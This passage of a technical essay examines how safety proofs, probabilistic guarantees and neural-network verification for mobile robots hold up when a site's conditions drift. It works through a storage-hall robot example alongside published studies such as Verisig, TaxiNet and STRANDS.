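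The engineering association IEEE has turned this approach into a standard, IEEE 2846-2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" motion of other road users. The aim, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), is to drive safely without constraining the vehicle unnecessarily. A companion guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to choose values for these assumptions and update them as a scenario develops. IEEE's working group warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

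"Reasonably foreseeable" is a sensible standard for a storage hall, but it is less stable there than on the road. Drivers have licences and traffic laws, while people in the hall have site rules that a new manager can change at short notice. If a new shift has tighter deadlines, people may start running between the racks routinely, even if the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen this when they chose their bound.

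### The price of a wide margin

The obvious defence against drift is to choose bounds so wide that the site will never exceed them. For the hall robot at 1.5 metres per second, the stopping-distance condition shows the cost, again in metres:

| Greatest speed of people | Dry floor, *b* = 2 | Wet floor, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s, standing still | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 m/s, walking | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 3 m/s, running | 3.5 | 6.5 |

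A robot that allows for runners on a wet floor needs three times as much room as one that allows for walkers on a dry floor. Without that room it must slow down, and Mitsch and colleagues note that the safe speed can drop to zero. If the robot has to pass through a door with 25 centimetres to spare on each side, and it allows for anything nearby moving at 1.5 metres per second, it may crawl through at 2 centimetres per second on the dry floor but may not start at all on the wet one.

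Some of this caution is unnecessary because door frames don't move. Mitsch and colleagues prove another version of the theorem in which each obstacle has its own speed bound. With a bound of zero for the frame, the robot can pass the door at about 0.7 metres per second on the dry floor and 0.5 on the wet one. But the sensing software must then distinguish the frame from a person standing in the doorway, and mistaking the person for the frame would be dangerous.

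A more precise calculation also avoided needless caution in the drone simulations. Kondo and colleagues tested a cruder planner that enlarged each obstacle once to cover the whole duration of the plan, instead of separately for each piece of it. It used the same speed bounds and true positions, but its success rate in the densest forest was 30% instead of 100%, because it often found no path. Engineers whose robot gets stuck should therefore try to make the calculation more precise before they lower a bound, since greater precision doesn't reduce protection against drift.

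### Fixed or adaptive bounds

A fixed bound stays the same in all conditions, so the engineers have to set it for the worst night they want to cover. They can justify it once, for example with brake tests on a soaked floor, and the site manager can read it and compare it with conditions in the hall. It works even if the robot can't detect that the floor is wet. But it restricts the robot as much on dry nights as on wet ones.

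An adaptive bound changes with the conditions, with *b* = 2 when the floor is dry and *b* = 1 when it is wet. The proof by Mitsch and colleagues permits this in principle, since they suggest using the braking power available on the current terrain. Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle, even for the harder equation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) speeds up a new calculation by choosing a better starting point, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on the robot's graphics processor.

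Faster solvers don't tell the robot which bound is true, however, and by the time it finds out it may be too late. Suppose it drives at 1.5 metres per second with a person 3 metres away, which is fine on a dry floor. Its wheels reach a puddle, and a perfect sensor reports the loss of grip at once. The robot brakes immediately, but if the person keeps walking towards it, it needs 3.4 metres. To be safe it would have had to slow down before the puddle. An adaptive bound must therefore be valid for all the floor that the robot may cross before it can stop, and the guarantee now depends on whatever estimates the grip ahead. (Noticing that a bound has already been broken is a separate problem.)

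The choice between fixed and adaptive bounds depends on how much a fixed bound would restrict the robot. If the hall robot fixes its braking bound at the wet value and can count on only 2.145 metres of clear space, it has to drive at 0.86 metres per second instead of 1.5. A 60-metre aisle then takes 70 seconds instead of 40, which hardly matters on a night patrol, so a fixed bound is the better choice there. A car that kept its wet-road distance on dry days would take up far more of the road, and a drone using a worst-case bound may find no path through a dense forest. For them, adaptive bounds are worth the extra risk, provided that the system starts from the cautious value and relaxes it only where it has evidence that the conditions ahead are good.

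## What happens to a probabilistic guarantee when the probabilities change?

Nobody can prove that the hall robot always gets back to its dock, but engineers can prove that it does so with at least a certain probability. This guarantee allows for an occasional blocked dock, but it can become false merely because familiar events like this become more frequent.

### Ten doorways

Suppose the robot passes through ten doorways on each patrol and gets stuck in each with probability 0.01. This is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. It has twelve states, one for each number of doorways passed, from zero to ten, and one for "stuck". The probability of completing the patrol is 1 from "ten passed" and 0 from "stuck". From every other state, it is 0.99 times the probability from the state with one more doorway passed.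 Working backwards from "ten passed", the probability of completing the patrol from the start is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

Probabilistic model checking automates such calculations for requirements like

$$P_{\ge 0.9}\,(\Diamond\,\textit{patrol\_complete})$$

Probabilistic model checking can verify guarantees such as "the probability that the robot eventually completes its patrol is at least 0.9". *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify algorithms that make random choices. Tools such as PRISM and Storm now handle large models. One study of the Bluetooth protocol built Markov chains with more than ten billion states.

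If the robot has a choice, the model becomes a Markov decision process, in which each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Say the robot can avoid the doorways by a detour through the loading bay, which succeeds with probability 0.88. The model checker compares this with 0.90 for the doorways and returns the policy "use the doorways". According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, work on robots has clearly shifted from checking finished designs towards computing policies in this way.

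Then staff put shelves beside the doorways, and the chance of getting stuck rises to 0.03.

| Chance of getting stuck in a doorway | Chance of completing the patrol |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.015 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 | 0.74 |

A certificate that covers all runs would still hold after this change, but the guarantee of 0.90 does not. The policy is also no longer the best choice, because the detour would now succeed more often than the doorways. Engineers can calculate in advance how much the probabilities can change before a requirement is no longer met. If the site needs only 80% of patrols to succeed, the chance of failure at each doorway can rise to 0.022.

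### Probabilities set by hand

The 0.01 is invented for the example, but published studies also use probabilities that nobody has measured. In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that treats strawberry plants at night with ultraviolet light, which harms human eyes. They wanted to know how likely a person is to come within three metres of the robot while it moves between rows. Their model combines a person, the robot and a detector that makes the robot pause, and their tools translate it into a Markov chain for PRISM.

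A person who knows the risk decides to approach with probability 0.5, moves on to within seven metres with probability 0.5, and enters the three-metre zone with probability 0.3. For a curious person who is determined to reach the robot, all three values are 1. A normal detector notices people with probability 0.7 between three and seven metres and 0.4 further away, while a high-performance one notices them with probability 0.99 at both distances. Without a working detector, the probability of injury was above 0.1. The normal detector reduced the risk by a factor of about 10 and the high-performance one by about 100. Warning people also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level.

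Adam and colleagues chose these values themselves, which is reasonable for comparing designs early in development, but the results are not estimates of the risk in a particular farmer's field. If dew on the lens reduces a high-performance detector to the level of a normal one, the risk in their model rises about tenfold. Adam and colleagues leave checks of the detector during operation to future work.

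### Ranges instead of numbers

Engineers who don't know a probability exactly can use an interval Markov model, which gives each transition probability as a range. If the chance of getting stuck in a doorway is between 0.005 and 0.015, the robot completes its patrol with probability at least 0.985¹⁰, or about 0.86. This guarantee still holds if the chance of getting stuck changes but stays within the range. If it rises to 0.03, the probability of completing the patrol falls to about 0.74, well below the guaranteed minimum.

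For larger models, the standard calculation is called robust value iteration:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\;\min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_k(s')$$

- *V*ₖ(*s*) is the probability of reaching the goal from state *s* within *k* steps, if the robot chooses as well as it can and the probabilities are as bad as the ranges allow. It is always 1 at the goal and 0 in "stuck". Everywhere else it starts at 0.
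- 𝒫(*s*, *a*) contains every way of assigning probabilities to the next states after action *a* that respects the ranges and adds up to 1.
- The sum is the chance of success after action *a* for one such assignment. The minimum picks the worst assignment, and the maximum then picks the action whose worst case is best.
- The program repeats the step until the values hardly change.

The minimum is easy to compute. Suppose a crossing can end in three ways: through (probability 0.90 to 0.98), turned back (0.01 to 0.08) or stuck (0.005 to 0.015). The program first gives every outcome its lowest probability, which leaves 0.085 to distribute. Starting with the worst outcome, it raises "stuck" to 0.015 and then "turned back" to 0.08. The remaining 0.005 goes to "through", which brings it to 0.905.

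The policy this calculation produces is called robust, and it may differ from the ordinary best policy. If the detour through the loading bay succeeds with probability 0.87 to 0.89, even its worst case is better than the doorways' 0.86, so a robot following the robust policy takes the detour. That choice turns out well when the shelves arrive, but partly by luck, because the calculation didn't include a value of 0.03.

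The formula lets the worst case be different in each state. Whether that is realistic depends on whether the probabilities stay fixed or can change at each step. Suppose the robot has to drive through an open fire door and return later to photograph it closed. The door is open with some probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If the same value applies to both visits, the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the value can change between visits, the worst case is that the door is open with probability 0.3 on the first visit and 0.7 on the second, so the robot's probability of success can be as low as 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

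The lower figure is the one to use for a site that changes over time, because the door may be open less often in the morning and more often in the afternoon, but it is needlessly pessimistic for a site that never changes. Both readings give 0.86 for the ten doorways, since the worst value is 0.015 every time. That guarantee therefore holds even if the chance varies between doorways and between nights, as long as it never exceeds 0.015.

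### Fifteen hundred crossings

To justify a range of 0.005 to 0.015, somebody has to count. For a true value *p* and a margin of ±δ, the usual approximation for 95% confidence requires

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

crossings. With *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, this comes to about 1,500. At ten doorways a night, the robot needs five months.

A stricter method takes far longer. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the standard interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any number of samples and any true value. It has a margin of

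$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

where γ is the permitted chance of error and *N* the number of samples. With γ = 0.05 and the same margin, the hall robot would need about 74,000 crossings, or 20 years of patrols. The formula is so demanding because it takes no advantage of the fact that the robot rarely gets stuck. Methods designed for counting successes and failures do much better, but they can't avoid the basic problem that rare events take a long time to count.

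Suppose the site changes during the count, with the shelves arriving halfway through the five months. The robot gets stuck about 7 times in the first 750 crossings and 23 times in the rest, which is 30 times in 1,500, or 0.02. The 95% interval, from about 0.013 to 0.027, contains neither the old probability nor the new one. The "worst case" calculated from it, a success rate of 0.76, is better than the true rate of 0.74. More data wouldn't have prevented this, because the formula assumes that the probability is the same for all crossings, and the site is more likely to change during a longer count.

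### Learning that can forget

Suilen and colleagues propose intervals that adapt when new data contradict old ones. Each bound becomes a weighted average of its previous value and the new observations:

$$\text{new bound} = \frac{n \times \text{old bound} + k}{n + N}$$

Here *N* is the number of new crossings, *k* is the number in which the robot got stuck, and *n* is the weight given to the old bound, measured in crossings. *n* takes a large value when the new data fit the old intervals and a small value when they don't, so contradictory data have more influence.

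Suppose the old interval is 0.005 to 0.015, and *n* is 1,000 if the data fit and 500 if they don't. The robot then gets stuck 3 times in 100 crossings. That rate, 0.03, is outside the interval, so *n* is 500 and the new interval is about 0.009 to 0.0175. Suilen and colleagues say that such a conflict can also widen an interval, but under the rule as printed, this can happen only when a step has at least three possible outcomes. If a crossing can end only in "through" or "stuck", the interval moves but still narrows, even though conflicting data should make the estimate less certain.

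Since *n* grows with every crossing, an experienced robot would learn more and more slowly. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap *n* for environments that may change. If the old estimate counts for 1,500 crossings, the hall robot needs 150 nights without a cap to move its estimate halfway from the old probability to the new one, but only about three weeks with a cap of 300. However, the capped estimate is less precise because it rests mainly on the last few hundred crossings, in which the robot normally gets stuck only a handful of times.

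The team tested this on small artificial problems, repeating each experiment 100 times. In one, an agent must move along a chain of 30 states. One action takes it forward with probability 0.95 and back to the start with probability 0.05, another reverses these probabilities, and a third makes both outcomes equally likely. After between 100 and 100,000 attempts, the team swapped the probabilities so that the best action became the worst. An agent that kept its old policy would then need 29 forward moves in a row, each with probability 0.05. Of the methods compared, only the adaptive intervals led to the best policy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with a lower cap.

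The team left intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality out of this test, arguing that their guarantees "lose all meaning" when the underlying distribution changes. The adaptive intervals follow the change, but no theorem gives the probability that they contain the true value at any given moment. The method also requires engineers to know which transitions are possible, so it can detect that the robot gets stuck more often but not that people have started pushing it.

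In these tests, the agent took a random action instead of its preferred one in a fifth of its steps, and Suilen and colleagues found that this exploration was necessary, especially on the chain. Exploring this way is awkward for a real robot. A hall robot that always takes the detour collects no data about the doorways, so it won't find out when staff remove the shelves. To keep its model up to date, it would sometimes have to drive into doorways where it expects to get stuck.

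### Failures that have not happened yet

Some probabilities, such as the chance that a robot breaks down permanently, matter most before any such event has been observed. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for robots that inspect and repair underwater structures. It uses continuous-time Markov chains, which have rates (events per hour) instead of probabilities per step. Given ranges for these rates, a model checker computes ranges for results such as the probability that the mission succeeds.

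For events that happen regularly, an expert supplies an initial rate λ₀ and the number of hours of observation *t*₀ that this opinion is worth. After *n* events in *t* hours, the estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0 + n}{t_0 + t}$$

Suppose several experts expect between 0.1 and 0.3 blocked aisles per hour, and their opinion is given the same weight as 100 hours of observation. A new shift pattern then raises the true rate to 0.6, and the robot meets 30 blocked aisles in the next 50 hours. The updated estimates run from 0.27 to 0.40, which is closer to the true rate but still below it.

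For one-off events, Zhao and colleagues ask the expert for much less: a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most one breakdown in 10,000 hours". Infinitely many probability distributions fit this statement. Their theorem gives the lowest and highest estimates of the breakdown rate that any of these distributions would produce after *t* hours without a breakdown. After 1,000 hours, the estimates range from zero to about 1.4 breakdowns per 10,000 hours. After 10,000 hours, they range from zero to about 1.04. The upper end never falls below the expert's figure of one, however long the robot runs without a breakdown.

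This caution is sensible, because a clean record provides little evidence about very rare failures. But the model also assumes a constant failure rate, so 10,000 hours without a failure on a dry floor still count in full after a roof leak makes the floor wet.

### Nights that differ

Conditions may also vary from one night to the next. Suppose one night in five is busy, with a 0.03 chance of getting stuck in each doorway, and the others are quiet, with a 0.005 chance in each. The average over all crossings is 0.01, and the robot completes about 91% of its patrols, so the original model looks right. But on a busy night it completes only 74%. An interval wide enough for both kinds of night gives 0.74 as the worst case but doesn't indicate how often to expect it.

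Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, calculate a bound on how well a policy will perform when the probabilities change. In their main example, a drone has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, in weather that differs from day to day. They generated 600 simulated environments at random and used half of them to compute a policy. In each of the other 300, they estimated the transition probabilities as intervals from up to a million simulated flights, then computed the policy's worst-case performance within those intervals.

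In the least favourable of these environments, the drone's true probability of success was 0.711, and the intervals were tight enough to certify 0.71. With 99% confidence, the probability of success would fall below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of further environments from the same source. When the team generated 1,000 new environments, it fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them.

The bound comes from a sampling argument. If more than about 1.5% of all environments were worse than the worst of 300 random ones, the probability that all 300 draws missed them would be at most 0.985³⁰⁰, or about 0.01. The bound is 2.7% instead of 1.5% because Schnitzer and colleagues know each environment only through its intervals, a few of which might be wrong. Users can ignore the worst samples to get a better guarantee at a higher risk. Ignoring the worst ten raised the risk bound to 7.5%, and 5.7% of the new environments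 were worse than the guarantee.

This guarantee covers variation, which is more than a single interval model offers, but it does not cover drift, because it requires the next day's weather to come from the same distribution as the samples. If all 300 samples are summer days, the 2.7% doesn't apply to winter. A real hall could not supply this much data, which would take 600 nights with up to a million patrols each. Engineers would need a simulator and would have to assume its busy nights resemble real ones.

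### Change at a limited speed

Where conditions change gradually, engineers can assume a bound on the rate of change. Suppose they know that the chance of getting stuck is at most 0.015 today and rises by no more than 0.0005 a week. After *w* weeks, the robot still completes its patrol with probability at least

$$(1 - 0.015 - 0.0005\,w)^{10}$$

This stays above 0.80 for 14 weeks, so the certificate expires then, and the engineers have to measure again before it does. But measuring takes 1,500 crossings, which take five months. At this rate of drift, the chance could rise by 0.011 in that time, which is more than the full width of the interval the crossings are meant to establish.

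Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into planning. Their agent knows the probabilities at the present moment *t*₀, which they call a snapshot, but not how they will develop. For a later time *t*, it considers every model *p* that satisfies

$$W_1(p,\,p_{t_0}) \le L\,(t - t_0)$$

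*W*₁ measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, and *L* is the most the distribution can change in one step. The allowed set therefore grows with time, as does the circle of positions a walking person could reach in a proof about motion. The agent searches a tree of possible futures, choosing the best action on its own turns and assuming the worst allowed probabilities on the others.

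To make the search manageable, Lecarpentier and Rachelson compare each future model only with today's snapshot, not with the model one step earlier. This permits sudden jumps that the true bound would exclude, so the plan errs on the side of caution. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and in their experiment they looked only six steps ahead.

In that experiment, an agent stands on a bridge between two goals, with holes on either side. The goal on the right is closer. At first the agent never slips, but over time one or both halves of the bridge become slippery. A planner that relied on the snapshot always went right, which worked well if only the left side became slippery and failed badly if the right side did. The cautious planner always went left, and its results varied much less. In the worst 5% of runs, it did better on average than even a planner that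 was told in advance exactly how the bridge would change, because that planner maximized its average result over all runs.

The method makes two assumptions about the environment that are hard to meet in the hall. The first is that the snapshot is correct, but the doorway calculation shows how slowly a robot learns even one small probability. The second is that the probabilities change no faster than the bound *L* allows. That is plausible for floor wear or lengthening winter nights, but a new shift pattern can change the probabilities all at once, and a bound loose enough to cover that would be too loose to be useful.

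### What long deployments showed

Real robots have operated long enough to provide examples of such data. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes mobile robots that patrolled an office building for a security company and guided visitors in a care home. Over four deployments in 2014 and 2015, they operated for 104 days and drove 116 kilometres. The longest run lasted 28 days.

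The robots kept a fixed map of the walls and a fixed network of routes, and reset their estimated position whenever they docked. They also recorded observations, such as whether a door was open, and a component called FreMEn turned these into models of recurring patterns that could predict future conditions. Route planning also adapted to experience. This division between fixed and learned parts is close to the one interval models assume, in which the possible transitions stay the same and only their probabilities change.

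Models of recurring patterns suit a site where Friday nights are always busy, since they treat a regular change as part of the model instead of as drift, but they need more data. The hall robot needs five months of patrols to estimate a single average to within half of its true value, and over a year to estimate busy and quiet nights separately with the same accuracy.

The navigation records show why the split can still be useful. In the two deployments of 2015, the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from trouble, and 900 (39%) succeeded. The success rate varied widely with the type of trouble. It was 54% when something had pressed the bumper and the robot asked people for help, 42% when the robot couldn't find a path, and only 6% when it was stuck on carpet. A model with a single recovery probability of 0.39 would be badly wrong in a building that replaced its hard floors with carpet,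 even if it had been accurate the year before.

The largest change in the record came from the engineers. In 2014, the robots needed 36 runs to cover 42 days, an average of little more than a day per run. In 2015, seven runs covered 62 days, or about nine days each. Hawes and colleagues attribute most of the early failures to fragile software, which they had since improved. A failure rate learned in 2014 would have been almost eight times too high a year later. The seven runs of 2015 are too few to give a precise new rate, and they ended for varied reasons: two because of bugs in the team's own software, four because of faults in other software or hardware, and one because a decorator switched the robot off.

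## What happens to a proof when the sensors see the site differently?

The hall robot stops for a person only if the percept "obstacle ahead" appears when somebody is there. On many robots, a neural network produces such percepts from camera images or from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. To prove that the percept always appears, engineers would have to describe every image that the hall can produce. They can bound braking or give a range for the chance of a blocked doorway, but no formula separates the images a camera could record in the hall from those it could not.

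A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and almost all of them look like static. An unrestricted environment model would let any of these images reach the network, including a picture of an empty aisle while a person stands in front of the robot, so no proof about how the robot behaves around people could succeed. A model that restricted the images would have to describe how every lamp, jacket and puddle affects every pixel.

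### Verifying a network or verifying a robot

Tools for verifying neural networks avoid this problem by starting from given inputs. As Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, explain, such a tool takes a network *N*, a condition *P* on its inputs and a description *Q* of wrong outputs, and determines whether

$$\exists x : P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))$$

If no such *x* exists, the network behaves correctly on every input that satisfies *P*. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases, and existing tools can only handle relatively small networks.

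For images, *P* usually describes the neighbourhood of one picture. Engineers might take a photograph of a person in an aisle and prove that the network still reports an obstacle if every pixel changes by up to 2%. That rules out a miss caused by slight camera noise. But new lamps may brighten half the picture by 40%, or the next person may wear a different jacket, and the proof doesn't cover either of those images.

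Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, consider a more realistic change, a camera that has shifted slightly. They leave the large image-processing part of the network out of the formal calculation and instead measure how much its output varies when the camera moves. They then compute how this variation affects the smaller part that chooses the action. Conformal prediction, which derives an error margin from held-out data, turns the result into a limit on how much the action changes, which holds with a stated probability. The limit applies only to shifts like those sampled, so it does not cover new lamps or a forklift knocking the camera much further.

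Even a perfect result about a network doesn't cover how the robot moves. Suppose a network estimates the robot's heading to within one degree. If the estimate is always a full degree off to the same side and nothing corrects it, the robot will be about a metre off its line by the end of a 60-metre aisle. To verify the robot, engineers have to analyse the whole loop, in which the robot's position determines the image, the image determines the estimate, the estimate determines the command, and the command changes the position.

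In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a modeled car with a neural controller never hits the cars ahead or behind in its lane, however long the trip. In the process, they found that the specification they had received did not match the simulator that came with it, and a real site is harder to match than a simulator.

### The racing car in the corridor

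Lidar is easier to model than a camera because its readings follow from geometry. If a flat wall is at distance *d* and a ray meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the lidar should measure *d*/cos α. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues used this formula in *Case Study* (2019) to verify a small racing car in a loop of corridors with right-angled turns. The car reaches about 2.4 metres per second, and a neural network turns the lidar distances into a steering angle ten times a second. The team trained the networks by trial and error in a simulation of the same corridors.

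The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough for one turn. It could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. The team's tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as equations like those for the car's motion, then computes the reachable set of the two together. To keep the approximation tight, the team cut the strip into slices of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres and verified each one separately. With 21 rays, a slice took 1 to 2.5 hours on average.

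A full scan has 1,081 rays. Verisig verified seven of the twelve networks that used 21 rays. With 41 rays it almost finished one network, with two of its 100 slices still running after 24 hours, and with 61 rays it finished none. The network took up only about a tenth of the time. The model of the corridor was harder to handle because, when the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

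The team then tested all twelve networks on a car in a real corridor with the same dimensions as the modeled one. The real corridor had reflective surfaces, which the model did not include. When such a surface deflects a ray, the lidar detects no obstacle in that direction, even if a wall is close by. The formula never produces such a reading, so the environment model did not cover scans with missing walls. The team ran each network ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them all uncovered.

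| Networks | Crashes with surfaces covered | Crashes with surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that Verisig verified | 6 in 70 runs | 23 in 70 runs |
| Five that it could not verify | 5 in 50 runs | 21 in 50 runs |
| All twelve | 11 in 120 runs | 44 in 120 runs |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behavior in the covered corridor. Their counts give little support for this, since the networks that Verisig could not verify crashed about as often as the verified ones. Those networks were unverified because Verisig failed to finish, not because it found them unsafe. The covered runs are better evidence that the wall formula is fairly accurate where nothing reflects. The team attributes the crashes that still occurred there to lidar faults that it could not eliminate.

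In the uncovered corridor, one verified network crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. Both were trained with an algorithm called DDPG, whose six networks crashed 38 times in 60 runs. The six networks trained with another algorithm, TD3, crashed six times in 60. There was a hint of this difference in the proofs, where Verisig needed 0.2-centimetre slices for the two DDPG networks it verified but could use 0.5-centimetre slices for the TD3 networks with the same number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues take a smaller slice as a sign that a network may be more sensitive to its inputs.

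After seeing the fault, the team could reproduce it in simulation. With five random rays missing around the turn, the verified network that had crashed ten times was safe in 24% of runs, and two verified TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83%. But the team could not train a network that coped with the missing rays, so a better environment model alone would not have led to a useful certificate. In the storage hall, a delivery of pallets wrapped in shiny film could cause the same fault overnight without changing any dimension on the floor plan.

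### How wrong may the network be?

Engineers can also leave the images out of the proof and work backwards from the requirement. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculate which errors a network can make without endangering the system. Their example is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle to it. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

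In the smallest version, the model divides the taxiway into a left, a middle and a right band, and the aircraft can point left, straight or right. The network therefore has nine possible outputs. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The engineers check the controller and the aircraft's motion with a perfect network. They find no violation, so any later violation must involve an error in perception.
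2. They replace the network with one that may give any of the nine outputs at any time, wherever the aircraft really is, and find every run that breaks the requirement.
3. They hide the aircraft's true position, which the system can't observe directly. If a sequence of outputs belongs to even one bad run, it counts as bad.
4. They remove the bad sequences. Those that remain form the weakest assumption, which excludes only what the system has to exclude to be safe.

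Suppose the aircraft is in the right band and pointing right. Only a left turn keeps it safe, and the controller orders one for three of the network's nine possible outputs: "middle, pointing right", "right, pointing straight" and "right, pointing right". The network can therefore be wrong about the band or the heading, as long as the controller still orders a left turn. If the aircraft is in the middle and pointing straight, any single output is safe, because one wrong turn doesn't take it off the taxiway.

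The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network. With nine outputs, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has seven. With 303 outputs, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds.

If the network gave a permitted output for every image, the whole system would be safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network always do this. They suggest training and testing the network against the permitted outputs, and using a runtime monitor to check that its outputs are permitted. The monitor needs only the network's outputs, so it works in fog, at night or after the lamps are changed.

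It can do this because in the published model each order moves the aircraft to exactly one new state. The seven states of the assumption correspond to the seven combinations of band and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. In effect, the monitor calculates from past orders where the aircraft must be, and flags the next output if it would lead to a dangerous order there. The guarantee no longer depends on the light, but entirely on the model of the aircraft's motion. If the aircraft slides sideways on a wet taxiway, the calculated position is wrong and the monitor may accept an order that takes the aircraft over the edge.

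The monitor can also interrupt the aircraft during ordinary operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used a probabilistic model checker to estimate how often the monitor would raise an alarm. For both versions of the network they tested, the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version. Poor light would leave the guarantee intact but probably make the monitor interrupt the aircraft more often.

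This method could keep the hall robot in the middle of an aisle, but it could not protect people, because the robot's orders determine only its own position. If a person may be anywhere, any output of "no obstacle" may be false, and the only safe sequences are those in which the robot never drives. To let the robot drive safely, the engineers need another source of information about people, such as a second sensor with different weaknesses.

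### Measuring the errors, then measuring them again

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) accept that the network makes errors and measure how often. They divide the possible positions and speeds into small tiles, place the system in each tile many times, and count how often the network gives each estimate. From these counts they calculate a range for the probability of each estimate. They combine the ranges with the known controller and motion in an interval Markov model, and a model checker computes the worst-case probability of success.

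When the system moves to a new environment, or the old one changes, Peper and colleagues collect new pairs of true and estimated states and use them to work out which error probabilities are now plausible for each tile. They start with one imaginary observation of every possible estimate, add the real counts, and draw many sets of probabilities that fit the totals. If 70% of these sets lie within the old ranges, the researchers have 70% confidence that the old model still covers the tile. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system succeeds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

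In their main test, a simulated agent has to come within 2 units of a target without passing a barricade. The model has 576 tiles with 200 estimates each. From the far corner, the agent provably succeeds with probability at least 0.69. Peper and colleagues then ran the agent 1,000 times in each of several environments:

| Environment | Confidence that the model is still valid | Measured success rate |
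|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 0.65 to 0.78 | 100% |
| Estimates of the target shifted by 2.45 to 3 units (ten data sets) | 0 | 50.5% down to 2.5% |

The method separates the two groups perfectly, but the test was easy because each shift was larger than the 2-unit radius that the agent had to reach. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether the model still covered them, but a slowly dimming lamp would start with such shifts. The agent also has no camera, and a formula generates its errors. In the paper's other case, a network estimates a car's position on a hill from noisy pictures. The worst-case probability of success there is 0.9991, but that figure is for starting points close to the goal and near top speed, and the new data had the same noise level as the old.

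Peper and colleagues summarise the tiles by their median confidence, because a tile with few observations can have a very low value for no good reason. But the median can hide local changes. If an electrician replaces the lamps in one of the hall's twelve aisles, about a twelfth of the tiles change and the median hardly moves. The theorem behind the guarantee applies to their most conservative summary, not to the median. An engineer who used this method in the hall should therefore check each tile and collect more images wherever the confidence is low.

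Collecting the images takes work because each one must be paired with the robot's true position. A simulator supplies both. In the hall, a survey as large as the one for the simulated agent would need 115,200 images. At one image per second, that would take 32 hours, and another instrument would have to measure the robot's true position throughout. The guarantee also depends on the size of the tiles. In one comparison, the provable probability of success was 0.036 with tiles 1 unit wide and 0.695 with tiles 0.75 units wide, although the agent behaved the same way in both cases.

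### Proofs about generated images

A generative model can bring the images back into the proof. Engineers can train a network *G* that turns a few numbers *z*, such as the robot's position and the brightness of the lamps, into a picture of the hall. Connecting *G* to the perception network *N* makes a single network with only those few inputs. A verification tool can then try to prove that *N*(*G*(*z*)) is accurate for every *z* in some range, which covers infinitely many pictures instead of only those close to one picture.

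The proof covers only the pictures that *G* can make. If the engineers trained *G* on photographs from before the lamps changed, its pictures might never show the new glare, and turning up the brightness value will not necessarily produce it. Nor is *G* guaranteed to produce every picture of the old hall. Its pictures therefore cannot be assumed to over-approximate the real ones, so the containment argument that keeps a certificate valid under drift does not apply. Engineers can add a margin around each generated picture, but to choose the margin they would have to know how far *G*'s pictures are from real ones.

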